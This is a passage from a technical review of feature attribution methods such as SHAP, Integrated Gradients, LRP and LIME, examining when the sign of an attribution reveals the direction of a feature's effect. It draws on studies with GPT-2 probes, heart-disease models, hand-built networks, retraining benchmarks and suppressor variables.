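In the quadratic case, the exact value of the score is far more useful than its sign alone. Anyone who knows the family and the baseline can solve for a, which is 4 · (score + 1), and then compute the slope exactly. The slope is positive whenever the score is above −0.875. But only a reader who knows a great deal about the model can recover the slope this way, and the usual reading of the sign still fails.

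Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on trained networks, since a family of polynomials is not a sample of them. They used five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each, and measured how well the attributions separated cases where a statement about the model's behaviour was true from cases where it was false. They report the results as ROC curves, which plot, for each threshold of a decision rule, the share of true cases the rule catches against the share of false cases it wrongly flags. Random guessing gives a diagonal line.

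SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often close to that line. Gradients and LIME did better in some of the tests, so the results don't show that attribution fails in general. The experiments used small networks from that time and can't establish how the methods behave on today's largest models. But they weaken the objection, because nobody had designed these networks to defeat attribution methods, and because an ROC curve describes performance over many cases, not only the worst one.

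In a more recent test, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model. Their features were internal quantities, which they extracted from one layer with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a long list of mostly inactive features. They trained classifiers, called probes, to tell positive from negative film reviews by these features, and computed attributions for the probes. Then they raised 116 of the features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the change in its preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful".

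The size of the averaged SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores correlated weakly with the size of the effects, with rank correlations of about 0.26 to 0.28. The signed scores had almost no correlation with the signed effects. The correlation was −0.05 for the linear probe, where the two methods give identical scores. For a small nonlinear probe, it was −0.16 with SHAP and −0.05 with Integrated Gradients. None of these three values differed reliably from zero. The linear probe's plain weights correlated much more strongly with the signed effects, at +0.41.

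Averaging probably explains much of the gap. For the linear probe, the baseline is an average of similar data, so a feature's positive and negative distances from it nearly cancel over many examples. The sign of the remainder then depends almost entirely on which examples were sampled, even though the feature's weight has the same sign for all of them. Scores for single sentences agreed weakly with the direction of the effects, with average correlations of 0.14 and 0.09 among active features.

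The attributions in this test explain a probe, while the effects are measured in GPT-2, which may not use a feature in the same way. A score can therefore be faithful to the probe and still have the wrong sign for GPT-2. The result is a good reason not to infer GPT-2's behaviour from these signs, but it is weaker evidence that they are wrong about the probe.

### Asking the model directly

A user can check whether raising a feature raises the output by raising it and running the model again. A single run at 1.2 is enough to tell apart the three networks in the table. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach in general. They find that, once a user has defined a concrete task, evaluating the model many times can outperform much more complicated attribution methods.

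The amount of computation depends on the question. Trying ten new values for each of 20 features, one feature at a time, takes 200 runs. An exact Shapley calculation for the same features with a single baseline would take more than a million runs. If only small changes matter, one backward pass gives the slopes for all the features.

Questions about a whole neighbourhood take many more runs of the model to answer. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a higher income raises the score for every applicant who resembles a given one. Testing every combination of ten values for each of 20 features would take 10^20 runs. Random sampling takes fewer runs but gives a weaker guarantee. If a higher income lowers the score in 1% of the neighbourhood, about 300 random tests have a 95% chance of finding at least one such case. If it does so in only 0.01%, the same chance requires about 30,000 tests, and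 no number of random tests can rule out an exception.

Direct querying also requires the user to specify how much to raise a feature and what happens to the other features. There may be no natural way to raise a pixel or a word, so the user has to choose a replacement, much as attribution methods require a baseline. The answer holds only for the model, since in the world a change in one feature may bring changes in others.

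The people with the most reason to ask about a model's behaviour often can't query the model. An applicant rejected by a bank, for example, may receive an explanation but has no access to the model, so the applicant needs to know what else the bank must provide before an attribution supports a conclusion.

### SHAP dependence plots and a heart patient

Showing the scores of many cases together is also common. A SHAP dependence plot does this for one feature, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. The plot looks much like a chart of how the model responds to the feature.

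*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines such plots for models that predict heart disease from a public dataset. The main example is a model that adds up the outputs of 100 small decision trees. The paper imagines a doctor with a 43-year-old patient whose SHAP value for age is −0.22. In the plot for the whole dataset, most patients of about that age have values between −0.3 and −0.1, and the values rise to around zero at 53. The doctor might well conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if the same patient were ten years older.

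The same model provides a counterexample. For one patient and the 50 most similar ones, the SHAP values for age again rise with age. But when Günther and colleagues varied that patient's age and kept all other features fixed, the predicted risk fell as age increased.

The plot is calculated correctly, but it shows the SHAP values of only one feature. By completeness, the model's output is its average output plus the SHAP values of all the features, and changing a patient's age can also change the SHAP values of the other features. Günther and colleagues suggest exercise-induced angina (chest pain on exertion) as a possible example, since it might raise the score more at some ages than at others. Among the similar patients who have it, its SHAP value varies from 0.3 to 0.5, so something besides the angina itself must affect the score.

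These models are made of trees, but a neural network can do the same, because all it takes is an interaction. In the small network with the baseline (0, 0), hold x2 at 1 and raise x1:

| x1 | Shapley value of x1 | Shapley value of x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| 0.6 | +0.3 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| 1 | +0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

The score of x1 is positive in every row and grows as x1 grows, but the output falls. This is because each increase in x1 lowers the score of x2 by three times as much as it raises the score of x1. A dependence plot for x1 would show only the rise in x1's score.

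A plot can at least show when similar patients have attributions with opposite signs, which a single score cannot. Günther and colleagues also trained a random forest with trees of unlimited depth. Among one patient's 50 nearest neighbours, people of nearly the same age had SHAP values for age with opposite signs. A doctor who saw only one of those values could not tell how poorly it applied to the next patient.

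### Conditions that make the sign reliable

In some models, however, the sign of a score does reveal the direction of a feature's effect, provided the reader also knows the baseline. The simplest case is a monotone model, in which the output never changes direction as the feature rises. A positive score from occlusion, Integrated Gradients or single-baseline Shapley values then means that raising the feature tends to raise the output if the feature is above its baseline, and to lower it if the feature is below.

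Some developers build monotonicity into a model, for instance so that an extra missed payment can never improve a credit score. Even then, comparing two people's attributions requires care. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (2023) points out that Integrated Gradients lacks demand monotonicity, which means a feature's attribution can fall when the feature rises, even if the output rises too.

Increasing a feature can raise the model's output but lower that feature's Integrated Gradients score. One example is the function that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a zero baseline. When the input changes from (2.9, 3) to (3.1, 3), the output rises from 2.9 to 3, but the first feature's score falls from 2.9 to 0 because the second feature is now the smaller. The first feature's Shapley value rises from 1.45 to 1.5.

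In an additive model, a feature's SHAP value depends on that feature alone, so all the points in its dependence plot lie on one curve, which shows exactly how the output changes with the feature. The doctor's comparison between 43 and 53 would be correct for such a model. But a single score doesn't show how the output changes with the feature, even in an additive model. The impossibility theorem's counterexamples are additive, and so are the three networks with a score of +1 and slopes of +1, 0 and −1. The sign at one point only shows whether the feature's value contributes more or less than the baseline does.

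Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give a more general account of what a reader must know beforehand. They start with a class of models the reader considers possible. The prediction rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. They count an explanation as informative if, for some random samples of other inputs, the remaining models can no longer produce every set of predictions that was possible before the explanation. This is a weak requirement, since learning a little about a tiny neighbourhood is enough to meet it.

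For linear models, the gradient is informative about predictions at other inputs, because together with the prediction at the explained input it determines the whole model. If the models may also have smooth wiggles too small to matter in practice, the gradient becomes completely uninformative. Given any finite sample of other inputs, we can give the function any slope at the explained input by changing it only within a ball small enough to exclude the sample.

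Limiting how fast a model's slope can change guarantees that a nonzero gradient keeps its sign for some distance around the input. Suppose the slope for a feature is 2 and slopes can change by at most 10 per unit of distance. Then the slope must stay positive for any move shorter than 0.2. Limiting only how steep the model can be gives no such guarantee. A ReLU network's slope can jump where two linear regions meet, so a reader can trust the gradient's sign only as far as the border of the current region.

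Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and even for additive models with such trees as components, although SHAP values depend on a larger part of the input space. The SHAP values at an input depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that input. A random sample of continuous data almost never includes such points, so a deep enough tree can match any predictions on the sample without changing the SHAP values. The same is true of any finite number of explanations. SHAP becomes informative when the tree's depth is limited.

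Smoothness does not fully fix SHAP either. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs continuous models whose output can change only at a limited rate but whose SHAP scores are still misleading. In a simpler example from the paper, a feature that is relevant to the prediction has a SHAP score of 0.

These results are open to the same objection as the impossibility theorem, because they cover only what a reader can rule out with certainty. A reader who thinks wild models are unlikely may still learn something from a score. Günther and colleagues leave a version based on probabilities to future work. They also stress that an explanation must be informative to be useful, but that this is not enough. In the quadratic family, for example, the score determines the model completely, but its sign is nearly useless.

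A provider can supply the missing knowledge by reporting how stable the scores are. Suppose a model predicts a probability of 0.3, and the provider guarantees that each of ten SHAP values changes by at most 0.02 within some region around the input. By completeness, the prediction must then stay between 0.1 and 0.5 throughout that region. This makes the SHAP values informative about the level of the output, but not about its direction. In the heart-disease example, the SHAP values for age looked stable but still indicated the wrong direction.

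Inferring the direction of a feature's effect also requires each SHAP value to depend mainly on its own feature. In their paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues prove that the model is then approximately additive in the region. With d features, if the other features account for a variance of at most ε in each SHAP value, some additive model matches the predictions with a mean squared error of at most d²·ε. For ten features and ε = 0.0001, the root mean squared error is at most 0.1.

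An explanation card shows the user such checks. It contains the dependence plot for the patient and the 50 most similar patients. For each patient in the group, the provider varies the age within the group's range, runs the model and shifts the resulting curve so that it passes through that patient's point on the plot. Two dotted lines on the card mark the highest and lowest of these curves at each age. If the lines are close together, the doctor can use the plot as a rough guide to how the prediction changes with age. They are far apart for the patient whose predicted risk fell, so the doctor should not use that patient's plot this way.

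The dotted lines come from running the model at other ages, so this part of the card checks the direction by querying the model directly. The provider has the model and runs these queries for the doctor, who may not have access to it. Günther and colleagues think the provider should do this, because users can't be expected to work out for themselves which conclusions an explanation supports.

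## Experiments that test whether methods get the direction right

Testing the signs of an attribution requires knowing the correct ones, but people use attribution methods because they don't know how the network treats each feature. Some researchers therefore build a network or a dataset for which they know the correct signs in advance. Others test the signs indirectly, for instance by training a new network on only the pixels that a method scored highly.

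### Why a known dataset is not enough

A simple way to test an attribution method is to invent a dataset in which certain features determine the label, train a network on it until it makes no mistakes, and check whether the method highlights those features. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows what can go wrong with this test, using a dataset of two images. One has a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the upper left edge. The other has a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge.

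The trained network classified both images correctly. With only the objects at the edges, it was still right every time, but with only the central objects, its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Because the network had learned to ignore the centre, a method that gave the central objects a score of zero would have been right, but an answer key based on the dataset would have counted that score as an error.

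The same problem applies to signs, since a network may use a feature differently from how the data's designer intended. Benchmarks built on suppressor variables deliberately take their correct answers from the data, because they test for association with the target rather than for how the model uses a feature.

### A network with hand-set weights

To remove this uncertainty, Zhang and colleagues set all the weights of an image network by hand. Its task is to name the most common colour in a picture with four patches of different colours on a dark grey background. A pixel's colour consists of red, green and blue values, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255. A few ReLUs can check whether such a number x is greater than i:

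ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)) = 1 if x > i, and 0 otherwise

The result for i = 126 minus the result for i = 127 is 1 only when x is 127. Another unit switches on when all three values match a given colour. Later layers count the matching pixels, and the four counts are the logits.

After softmax, a pixel of the winning colour raises that colour's probability, and a pixel of any other patch colour lowers it. The answer key therefore marks the first kind of pixel +1, the second −1, and the background 0. The key is more reliable for signs than for sizes, because a pixel of the second most common colour lowers the probability more than a pixel of the rarest colour does, but both count as −1.

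Zhang and colleagues compare each heatmap with the key using two measures. Precision is the share of the map's total score that lies on the right pixels, and recall is how much of the key the map covers. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A method fails if its F1 is below 0.5. The test has three versions, which compare positive scores with positive pixels, negative scores with negative pixels, and all scores with all relevant pixels, whatever their sign.

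F1 can differ greatly depending on whether sign is counted. Suppose a picture has 200 positive pixels (the winning colour) and 400 negative pixels (the other colours), and a method gives all 600 scores of the same size but with random signs. Ignoring sign, its F1 is 1. For the positive pixels, about 100 of its 300 positive scores are correct, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. For the negative pixels, F1 is 0.57. Random signs would therefore pass one of the two signed tests, so the threshold of 0.5 is not demanding.

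DeepSHAP passed the test that ignores signs but failed both signed tests. It often gave negative scores to positive pixels and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues conclude that DeepSHAP can locate relevant features but is not effective at determining their direction.

Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline but passed with the true background colour, whose red, green and blue values are all 20. The two colours look nearly identical to a person, but the network treats them very differently. Trained networks often respond unpredictably to inputs unlike their training data, and Zhang and colleagues imitated this by adding units that switch on for any colour other than the background and the four patch colours. These units have random connections to the layers that count pixels, so a black image produces arbitrary counts, which affect every contribution measured from it. Some of the signs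 marked wrong may correctly describe the difference from black, whereas the answer key describes the difference from the background.

The same problem could explain DeepSHAP's wrong signs, because Zhang and colleagues ran it with a black baseline too. They also tested a version of the network without the arbitrary responses, in which black is as harmless as grey. On this version, DeepSHAP rose from last to first among eight methods on a test called Insertion. The test adds pixels to a blank image in order of their signed scores and records how quickly the class's probability rises. This suggests the baseline caused at least part of the failure, although Insertion is also sensitive to the arbitrary responses.

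LIME's result depended on how it divided the picture into regions, because every pixel in a region gets the same score and therefore the same sign. LIME failed with one standard algorithm for finding regions, passed narrowly with another, and did best with Segment Anything, a large model trained to outline objects. Grad-CAM passed the test for positive pixels, but it cannot find negative ones because it discards negative evidence.

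### Known contributions to a climate prediction

A trained network can have an approximate answer key if it has learned a known formula almost perfectly. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature. Each map has 458 grid points, whose values are departures from the normal temperature and are correlated in the same way as real observations. The quantity to predict, a stand-in for the climate of some region, is a sum of one function per grid point:

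y = C1(x1) + C2(x2) + … + C458(x458)

Each function consists of straight pieces with random slopes and equals zero at normal temperature. With a baseline of zero, a grid point's contribution is the value of its function, including its sign. A ReLU network with six hidden layers explained slightly more than 99% of the variation in y on new maps, compared with 65% for a linear model.

Mamalakis and colleagues then measured the correlation between each method's heatmap and the true contributions on 100,000 maps:

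| Method | Average correlation with the true contributions |
|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | about 0 |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, basic LRP | about 0.8 |

SmoothGrad averages the slopes over noisy copies of the input. On one map, the plain gradient was negative across the eastern tropical Pacific, which had contributed positively, and positive in the tropical Atlantic, which had contributed negatively. These slopes may still be correct, because a slope and a contribution can differ in sign wherever the temperature is below normal. A benchmark that scored methods against the true slopes could well rank the gradient first.

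LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 lost the signs completely, since it gives every feature the same sign as the prediction. It counted evidence against the prediction as evidence for it, rather than leaving it out. On one map with a positive prediction, it marked the whole Atlantic as positive, although the Atlantic had lowered the output. Across the test maps, its scores matched the absolute sizes of the true contributions better than they matched the positive contributions alone.

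A small network shows how this can happen:

f(x1, x2) = 2 ReLU(x1) − 3 ReLU(x1) + 5 ReLU(x2)

At (1, 1) the output is 4, and x1 contributes 2 − 3 = −1. The rule ignores the unit with the negative output weight and divides the 4 between the other two units in proportion to 2 and 5, so x1 scores about +1.14. In a linear model, x1 would have a single weight of −1 and would score zero. Mamalakis and colleagues found that when the model is linear, the rule gives scores only to features that contribute positively.

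A correlation of 0.8 does not measure how many signs are correct. It also understates how faithful the best methods are to the network, because the key is based on the formula, and the network can differ from it. Neighbouring grid points have similar temperatures, so the network can assign part of one point's effect to another and still predict well. The test is easy in one respect, because the formula has no interactions between grid points. If the network had learned the formula perfectly, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values would all give the exact contributions.

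### Removing pixels and retraining

Most networks have no answer key, even an approximate one, so researchers often test a method by changing pixels in order of their scores and watching the output, as Insertion does. Zhang and colleagues used AttributionLab to check such tests. They ranked eight methods by how well their positive scores matched the answer key, then compared this ranking with the rankings from three common tests. The rank correlation was 0.65 for Sensitivity-N, which compares the total score of randomly chosen pixels with the effect of changing them. It was 0.47 for Deletion, which removes the highest-scoring pixels first, and only 0.02 for Insertion.

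Without the network's arbitrary responses, the correlations were 0.81, 0.61 and 0.42. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the second set uses a key that ignores signs. Still, a correlation of 0.02 means that Insertion gave almost no information about which methods found the positive pixels.

Remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, is meant to solve this problem. The tester removes the highest-scoring pixels from every image in the dataset and retrains the network so that it can get used to images with missing pixels. If the method found the important pixels, the retrained network should do badly. Surprisingly, many popular methods did worse on this test than choosing pixels at random.

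Cai and colleagues (AAAI proceedings, March 2026) reproduced this result. When they used Integrated Gradients to choose which 90% of the pixels to remove from images of handwritten digits, a retrained network still recognised 97.0% of the digits, compared with 78.6% when they removed pixels at random.

### The Sign issue

Cai and colleagues blame much of this on the signs of the scores. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so those with the most negative scores stay until the end. These pixels can be highly informative. They may belong to the digit in the picture and also be evidence for another digit, or they may be weak positive contributors, which raise the correct logit but raise competing logits more.

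Suppose that a vertical stroke appears in all of 100 images of a 1, in 60 of 100 images of a 7, and in no other digit. Of the 160 images with the stroke, 60 are then 7s. In the images of a 1, the stroke has a positive score, so ROAR removes it. In the images of a 7, the stroke has a negative score because it is evidence for a 1, so ROAR leaves it in. After the removal, every image with the stroke is a 7, so the retrained network can learn to recognize a 7 by a stroke that was only weak evidence for a 7 before.

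Cai and colleagues call this the Sign issue and prove, using a first-order approximation, that such shared features become more informative about the class in which they survive. The leak is larger when the feature is more common in that class. If only 5 of the 100 sevens had the stroke, its survival would help the network very little.

ROAR therefore lowers a method's score for a correct attribution. If the method correctly marks the stroke in a 7 as evidence for a 1, ROAR leaves that clue in the image, but it would have removed the stroke if the method had scored it as positive.

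### Keeping the best pixels instead

One remedy is to remove pixels by the absolute size of their scores, which treats strong negative evidence as important. Another is to reverse the procedure. Keep-and-retrain (KEAR) keeps the pixels with the highest scores, removes all the others, and expects the retrained network to do well. With 90% of the pixels gone, Integrated Gradients produced these accuracies on three image datasets:

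| Dataset | Random 10% kept | Lowest-scoring 10% kept (ROAR) | Highest-scoring 10% kept (KEAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 78.6% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 63.3% | 79.5% | 83.9% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 60.2% | 60.7% | 72.0% |

Comparing the last two columns gives some evidence about the signs. If the signs are right, the highest-scoring pixels should support the correct class more directly than the lowest-scoring ones. Accuracy is higher in the last column, but on the digits the difference is only two percentage points. The most negative tenth of each image was nearly enough to identify the digit, which also shows that ROAR can be badly misleading.

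Retraining takes a lot of computing, so Cai and colleagues propose fine-tuning the explained network instead. Keep-and-fine-tune (KAFT) updates the whole network on 20% of the training images. KAFT-C, the version that needs the least computing, uses 10% of the images and updates only the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into logits. It can be about 100 times faster than full retraining, and it stays closer to the explained network because the earlier layers don't change. On the digits, keeping the top tenth of the pixels according to Integrated Gradients gave an accuracy of 96.5%, compared with 59.2% for plain gradients and 32.9% for a random tenth.

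On ImageNet, the results depended on the type of network. With a tenth of the pixels kept, Integrated Gradients reached 24.7% on ResNet50, a convolutional network, compared with 13.0% for random pixels. On Swin-T, an image transformer, it reached only 9.9%, compared with 8.0% for random pixels. A version of Integrated Gradients that averages over noisy copies of the images reached 42.9% on Swin-T.

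Cai and colleagues suggest two causes for the failure: long stretches of the path where the output hardly changes, and cancellation between features. Their example of cancellation is the function (x1 − x2)², which gives both features a score of zero at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). Adding noise wouldn't help in this example, because the slopes are proportional to the difference between the features and the noise averages out. Noisy slopes are a simpler explanation for the failure, since SmoothGrad reached 27.3% on the same network without a baseline, compared with 7.4% for plain gradients.

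None of these experiments checks the fine-tuning schemes against known signs. The argument for the schemes is that they rank Integrated Gradients first on the three smaller datasets, as Cai and colleagues expect from its theory, but someone who doubts the theory could count the same ranking against the schemes. The schemes also don't distinguish negative pixels from irrelevant ones if both are removed, and they can score a method higher for revealing the label through the pixels it keeps. If a method always kept the same bright spot for one class and a different spot for another, a network could learn the classes from the positions alone.

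### How often methods disagree about the sign

When the true direction of a feature's effect is unknown, researchers can still compare the methods with one another. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction, and 19 counted opposite signs for an important feature as a disagreement. One data scientist had seen an explanation in which bankruptcy contributed to the denial of a loan and another in which it counted against the denial.

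Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures. Sign agreement looks at the k features with the largest scores in each explanation:

sign agreement = (features in both top-k lists with the same sign) / k

Sign agreement falls when two methods give a feature opposite signs, but also when their lists of top features differ. If the methods share three of their top five features and agree on all three signs, their sign agreement is 0.6. It is also 0.6 if they share all five and disagree on two signs. A low value therefore doesn't show how often the methods disagree about a feature's sign.

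LIME and KernelSHAP had a sign agreement of 0.92 on photographs divided into large regions. They shared 95% of their top features, so they gave the same sign to roughly 97% of the shared features. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, a stricter measure that also requires features to have the same rank was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. The measure was about as low when signs were ignored, so much of that disagreement is about ranking.

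The users had no reliable way to settle these conflicts. In a second study, participants compared pairs of explanations for a network that predicts risk scores for criminal defendants and said which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7.0%. Their reasons included a method's theory or publication date, how well the result matched their intuition, and a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

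Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that most disagreement between methods comes from how they measure effects, not from differences in quality. For example, some methods give slopes, while others give contributions relative to different baselines. Opposite signs are therefore only weak evidence of an error. Agreement on the sign is also weak evidence that both methods are right, because methods that share an unsuitable baseline can make the same mistake.

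### Important features with no overall direction

Summaries of a whole dataset raise a further question, because a feature can matter in many predictions without having one direction. Global SHAP importance is the average absolute size of a feature's SHAP values, which removes the signs. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, give an example with two independent features that are symmetric around zero and have a variance of 1:

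f(x1, x2) = a(x1² − 1) + c·x2

If a is large, x1 is the more important feature. But raising x1 increases the output when x1 is positive and decreases it when x1 is negative, so the straight line that best fits the outputs has zero slope in x1. A plus or minus sign next to x1 in an importance ranking would therefore be meaningless.

The φ-table selects the most important features by SHAP and fits a linear formula to the model's outputs using only these features. For each feature, it reports the coefficient and a confidence interval. If the interval includes zero, the feature has no clear direction. The table also reports how much of the variation in the model's outputs the formula explains.

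Kim and colleagues tested this on a known function with two features that have a linear effect. The other features were a symmetric one like x1, a pair that matters only in combination, two that partly duplicate other features, and pure noise. In all 100 repetitions, the coefficients had the right sign for both linear features. About 56% of the features that SHAP selected as important had no clear direction. Features designed to have no direction were given a strong one in the table in only about 7% of cases.

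These results concern the signs of the fitted coefficients, not the signs of SHAP values for single predictions. In the example above, the SHAP value of x1 is positive when x1 is far from zero and negative when it is close. The experiment also used the known function directly, and the later ones used random forests instead of neural networks. In one of the later experiments, which used artificial outcomes based on California housing data, only 75% of the coefficients had the right sign, and the linear formula explained on average 22% of the variation in the forest's outputs.

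### What an answer key can cover

In the tests with known signs, the direction of a feature's effect doesn't depend on the other features. In the colour network, a pixel of the winning colour raises the probability whatever the other pixels are, and in the climate formula, each grid point has a separate effect. The correct sign is therefore clear once the baseline is fixed, but the tests leave out the cases where methods disagree most. In the running example at (2, 1), the methods disagree about x1 because they divide its interaction with x2 differently. To decide which score is correct, the designers of a benchmark would first have to choose how to divide the interaction, and their choice would favour the method that divides it that way.

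Researchers can avoid this choice by comparing the scores with how the network responds to a specified change, as Bilodeau and colleagues did in their experiments with ROC curves. However, each result then applies only to the kind of change tested.

None of these experiments tests attribution methods on a large language model whose signed contributions are known. The news classifier is an LSTM, an older type of text network, and its correct signs are unknown. Zhang and colleagues suggest building transformers by hand, as they did their colour network, by adding an attention module. This would show whether a method handles attention correctly when the answer is known, but it would not give the correct signs for a trained language model, where the effect of a word such as "not" can change direction with the rest of the sentence. For such a model, a tester would have to specify the change to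 the prompt whose effect the sign is supposed to predict, such as deleting the word or replacing it with a particular alternative.

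## Why training gives a feature a positive or negative weight

An attribution can correctly describe how a network responds to a feature without explaining why. Suppose raising a patient's age lowers the predicted risk. Older patients in the training data may have had a lower risk, the network may be using age to correct another measurement, or the sign of the effect may depend on the random initial weights. A linear model is enough to distinguish these explanations.

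### Association with the target

Training usually works by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights that reduce the error on the training examples. For a linear model with squared error, each step changes the weight of feature j by

change in wj = step size · average of (error · xj)

The error is the target minus the prediction, and all variables have an average of zero. Training therefore raises a weight if its feature tends to be high where the prediction is too low. If all weights start at zero, the error initially equals the target, so the first step gives each weight the sign of its feature's association with the target. Later steps fit only the error that remains, which can change a weight's sign.

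For two features scaled to a variance of 1, the final weight of the second is

w2 = (c2 − r · c1) / (1 − r²)

Here c1 and c2 are the features' covariances with the target, and r is the correlation between the features. If r is zero, the weight of x2 equals c2 and has the sign of the association. But if c1 = 0.6, c2 = 0.3 and r = 0.7, the weights are about 0.76 and −0.24. High values of x2 go with high targets overall, but with lower targets among cases with the same x1. For example, houses with more bedrooms may cost more in general but less than other houses of the same floor area. The negative weight reflects a real association that holds only when floor area is fixed.

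The formula can still give x2 a nonzero weight when c2 is zero. If r is 1, the formula becomes 0/0, and the data don't determine the weight.

### Cancelling noise

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a blood marker for a disease. The disease is equally common in both sexes, so sex alone doesn't predict who is ill. But the marker's normal level differs between the sexes, so a model can diagnose more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level.

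In symbols, the target is a signal s, and the features are

x1 = s + d and x2 = d

where d is a disturbance independent of s. The weights (1, −1) recover the signal exactly:

x1 − x2 = (s + d) − d = s

So x2, a suppressor variable, gets as large a weight as x1, although a model with x2 alone would do no better than chance. If s and d both have a variance of 1, the best model with x1 alone is 0.5 · x1, with a mean squared error of 0.5. Adding x2 reduces the error to zero.

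Gradient descent finds this solution in stages. From (0, 0) with a step size of 0.2, the first step changes only the weight on x1, giving (0.2, 0), because x2 has no association with the target. The prediction now contains some of the disturbance, so the error is associated with x2, and the second step gives (0.32, −0.04). The weights eventually reach (1, −1).

The sign of the suppressor's weight depends on how the feature records the disturbance. If x2 = −d, the weights become (1, 1). If x2 = d/10, they become (1, −10). Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the best weights when both features contain noise with a correlation of ρ and standard deviations of σ1 and σ2:

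w2 / w1 = −ρ · σ1 / σ2

The suppressor's weight is therefore negative when the noise in the two features is positively correlated. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weight of x2 is slightly larger in magnitude than that of x1.

The scores for single predictions can be even more misleading. With the weights (1, −1) and a baseline of zero, two cases with the same signal get these scores:

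| s | d | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +3 | −2 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | +2 | 1 |

In the second case, only the feature with no information about the signal has a positive score. The scores are correct for the model, but someone who took them as evidence about the disease would draw the wrong conclusion from both.

### Activation patterns

Stefan Haufe and co-authors proposed a correction for linear models in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). A model's weights describe how to extract a signal from the features. An activation pattern describes how the signal shows up in the features. The conversion is

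pattern = (covariance matrix of the features · weights) / variance of the output

If s and d have a variance of 1, then x1 has a variance of 2, x2 has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The output is s, whose variance is 1, so the pattern is

- for x1: 2 · 1 + 1 · (−1) = 1
- for x2: 1 · 1 + 1 · (−1) = 0

The pattern is also (1, 0) if x2 = −d, because the covariance and the weight both change sign.

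Each entry is the covariance between a feature and the model's output, divided by the output's variance. Its sign shows whether the feature rises or falls with the output across the data, not how the output would change if someone changed that feature alone. An entry can be zero for a suppressor or for a feature the model ignores. An ignored feature can also have a nonzero entry if it is correlated with features the model uses.

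The 2014 paper argues that the right analysis depends on the goal. The pattern is more useful to a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue, who needs to know where a function originates. The weights matter for a brain–computer interface, which needs an accurate reading of the signal.

### Which methods give suppressors a score

Haufe and colleagues list many methods that give suppressors nonzero scores, including gradients, LRP, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. This is unavoidable for a linear model because these methods return either the weight or the weight times the feature's distance from the baseline.

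Permutation importance also assigns importance to the suppressor. It shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much the predictions worsen. Shuffling x2 makes the model subtract another patient's disturbance, so the mean squared error rises from 0 to 2. Shuffling x1 raises it to 4, so the suppressor seems half as important as the feature that contains all the information.

The version of SHAP that preserves correlations has the same problem. Knowing x2 alone doesn't change the expected output, but once x1 is known, x2 shows how much of x1 is noise. If s and d are normally distributed, each with a variance of 1, the Shapley value of x2 is (s − d)/4, which is −0.25 in the first case of the table and +0.75 in the second.

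To test feature attribution methods, Wilming, Budding and colleagues trained linear classifiers on images they generated from a signal pattern, a distractor pattern and random noise. The correct answer was the set of pixels associated with the class. Most of the methods they tested could not distinguish these pixels from suppressors.

### Removing suppressors from non-linear explanations

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend activation patterns to models such as deep networks. Their method, PatternLocal, first approximates the network near one input with a linear formula, as LIME does. It then takes real training examples, gives more weight to those near the input, and measures how each feature varies with the formula's output:

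score of feature i = weighted covariance of xi and the formula's output / weighted variance of that output

Their example has the features x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, and the class depends on whether s1 and s2 have the same sign. The function (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3) cancels the disturbance d. Its slope for x3, the suppressor, is s1 − s2, so the sign of that slope changes from case to case. In a simulation with 2,500 examples, LIME, KernelSHAP and gradients gave x3 substantial scores, while PatternLocal gave it scores of almost zero.

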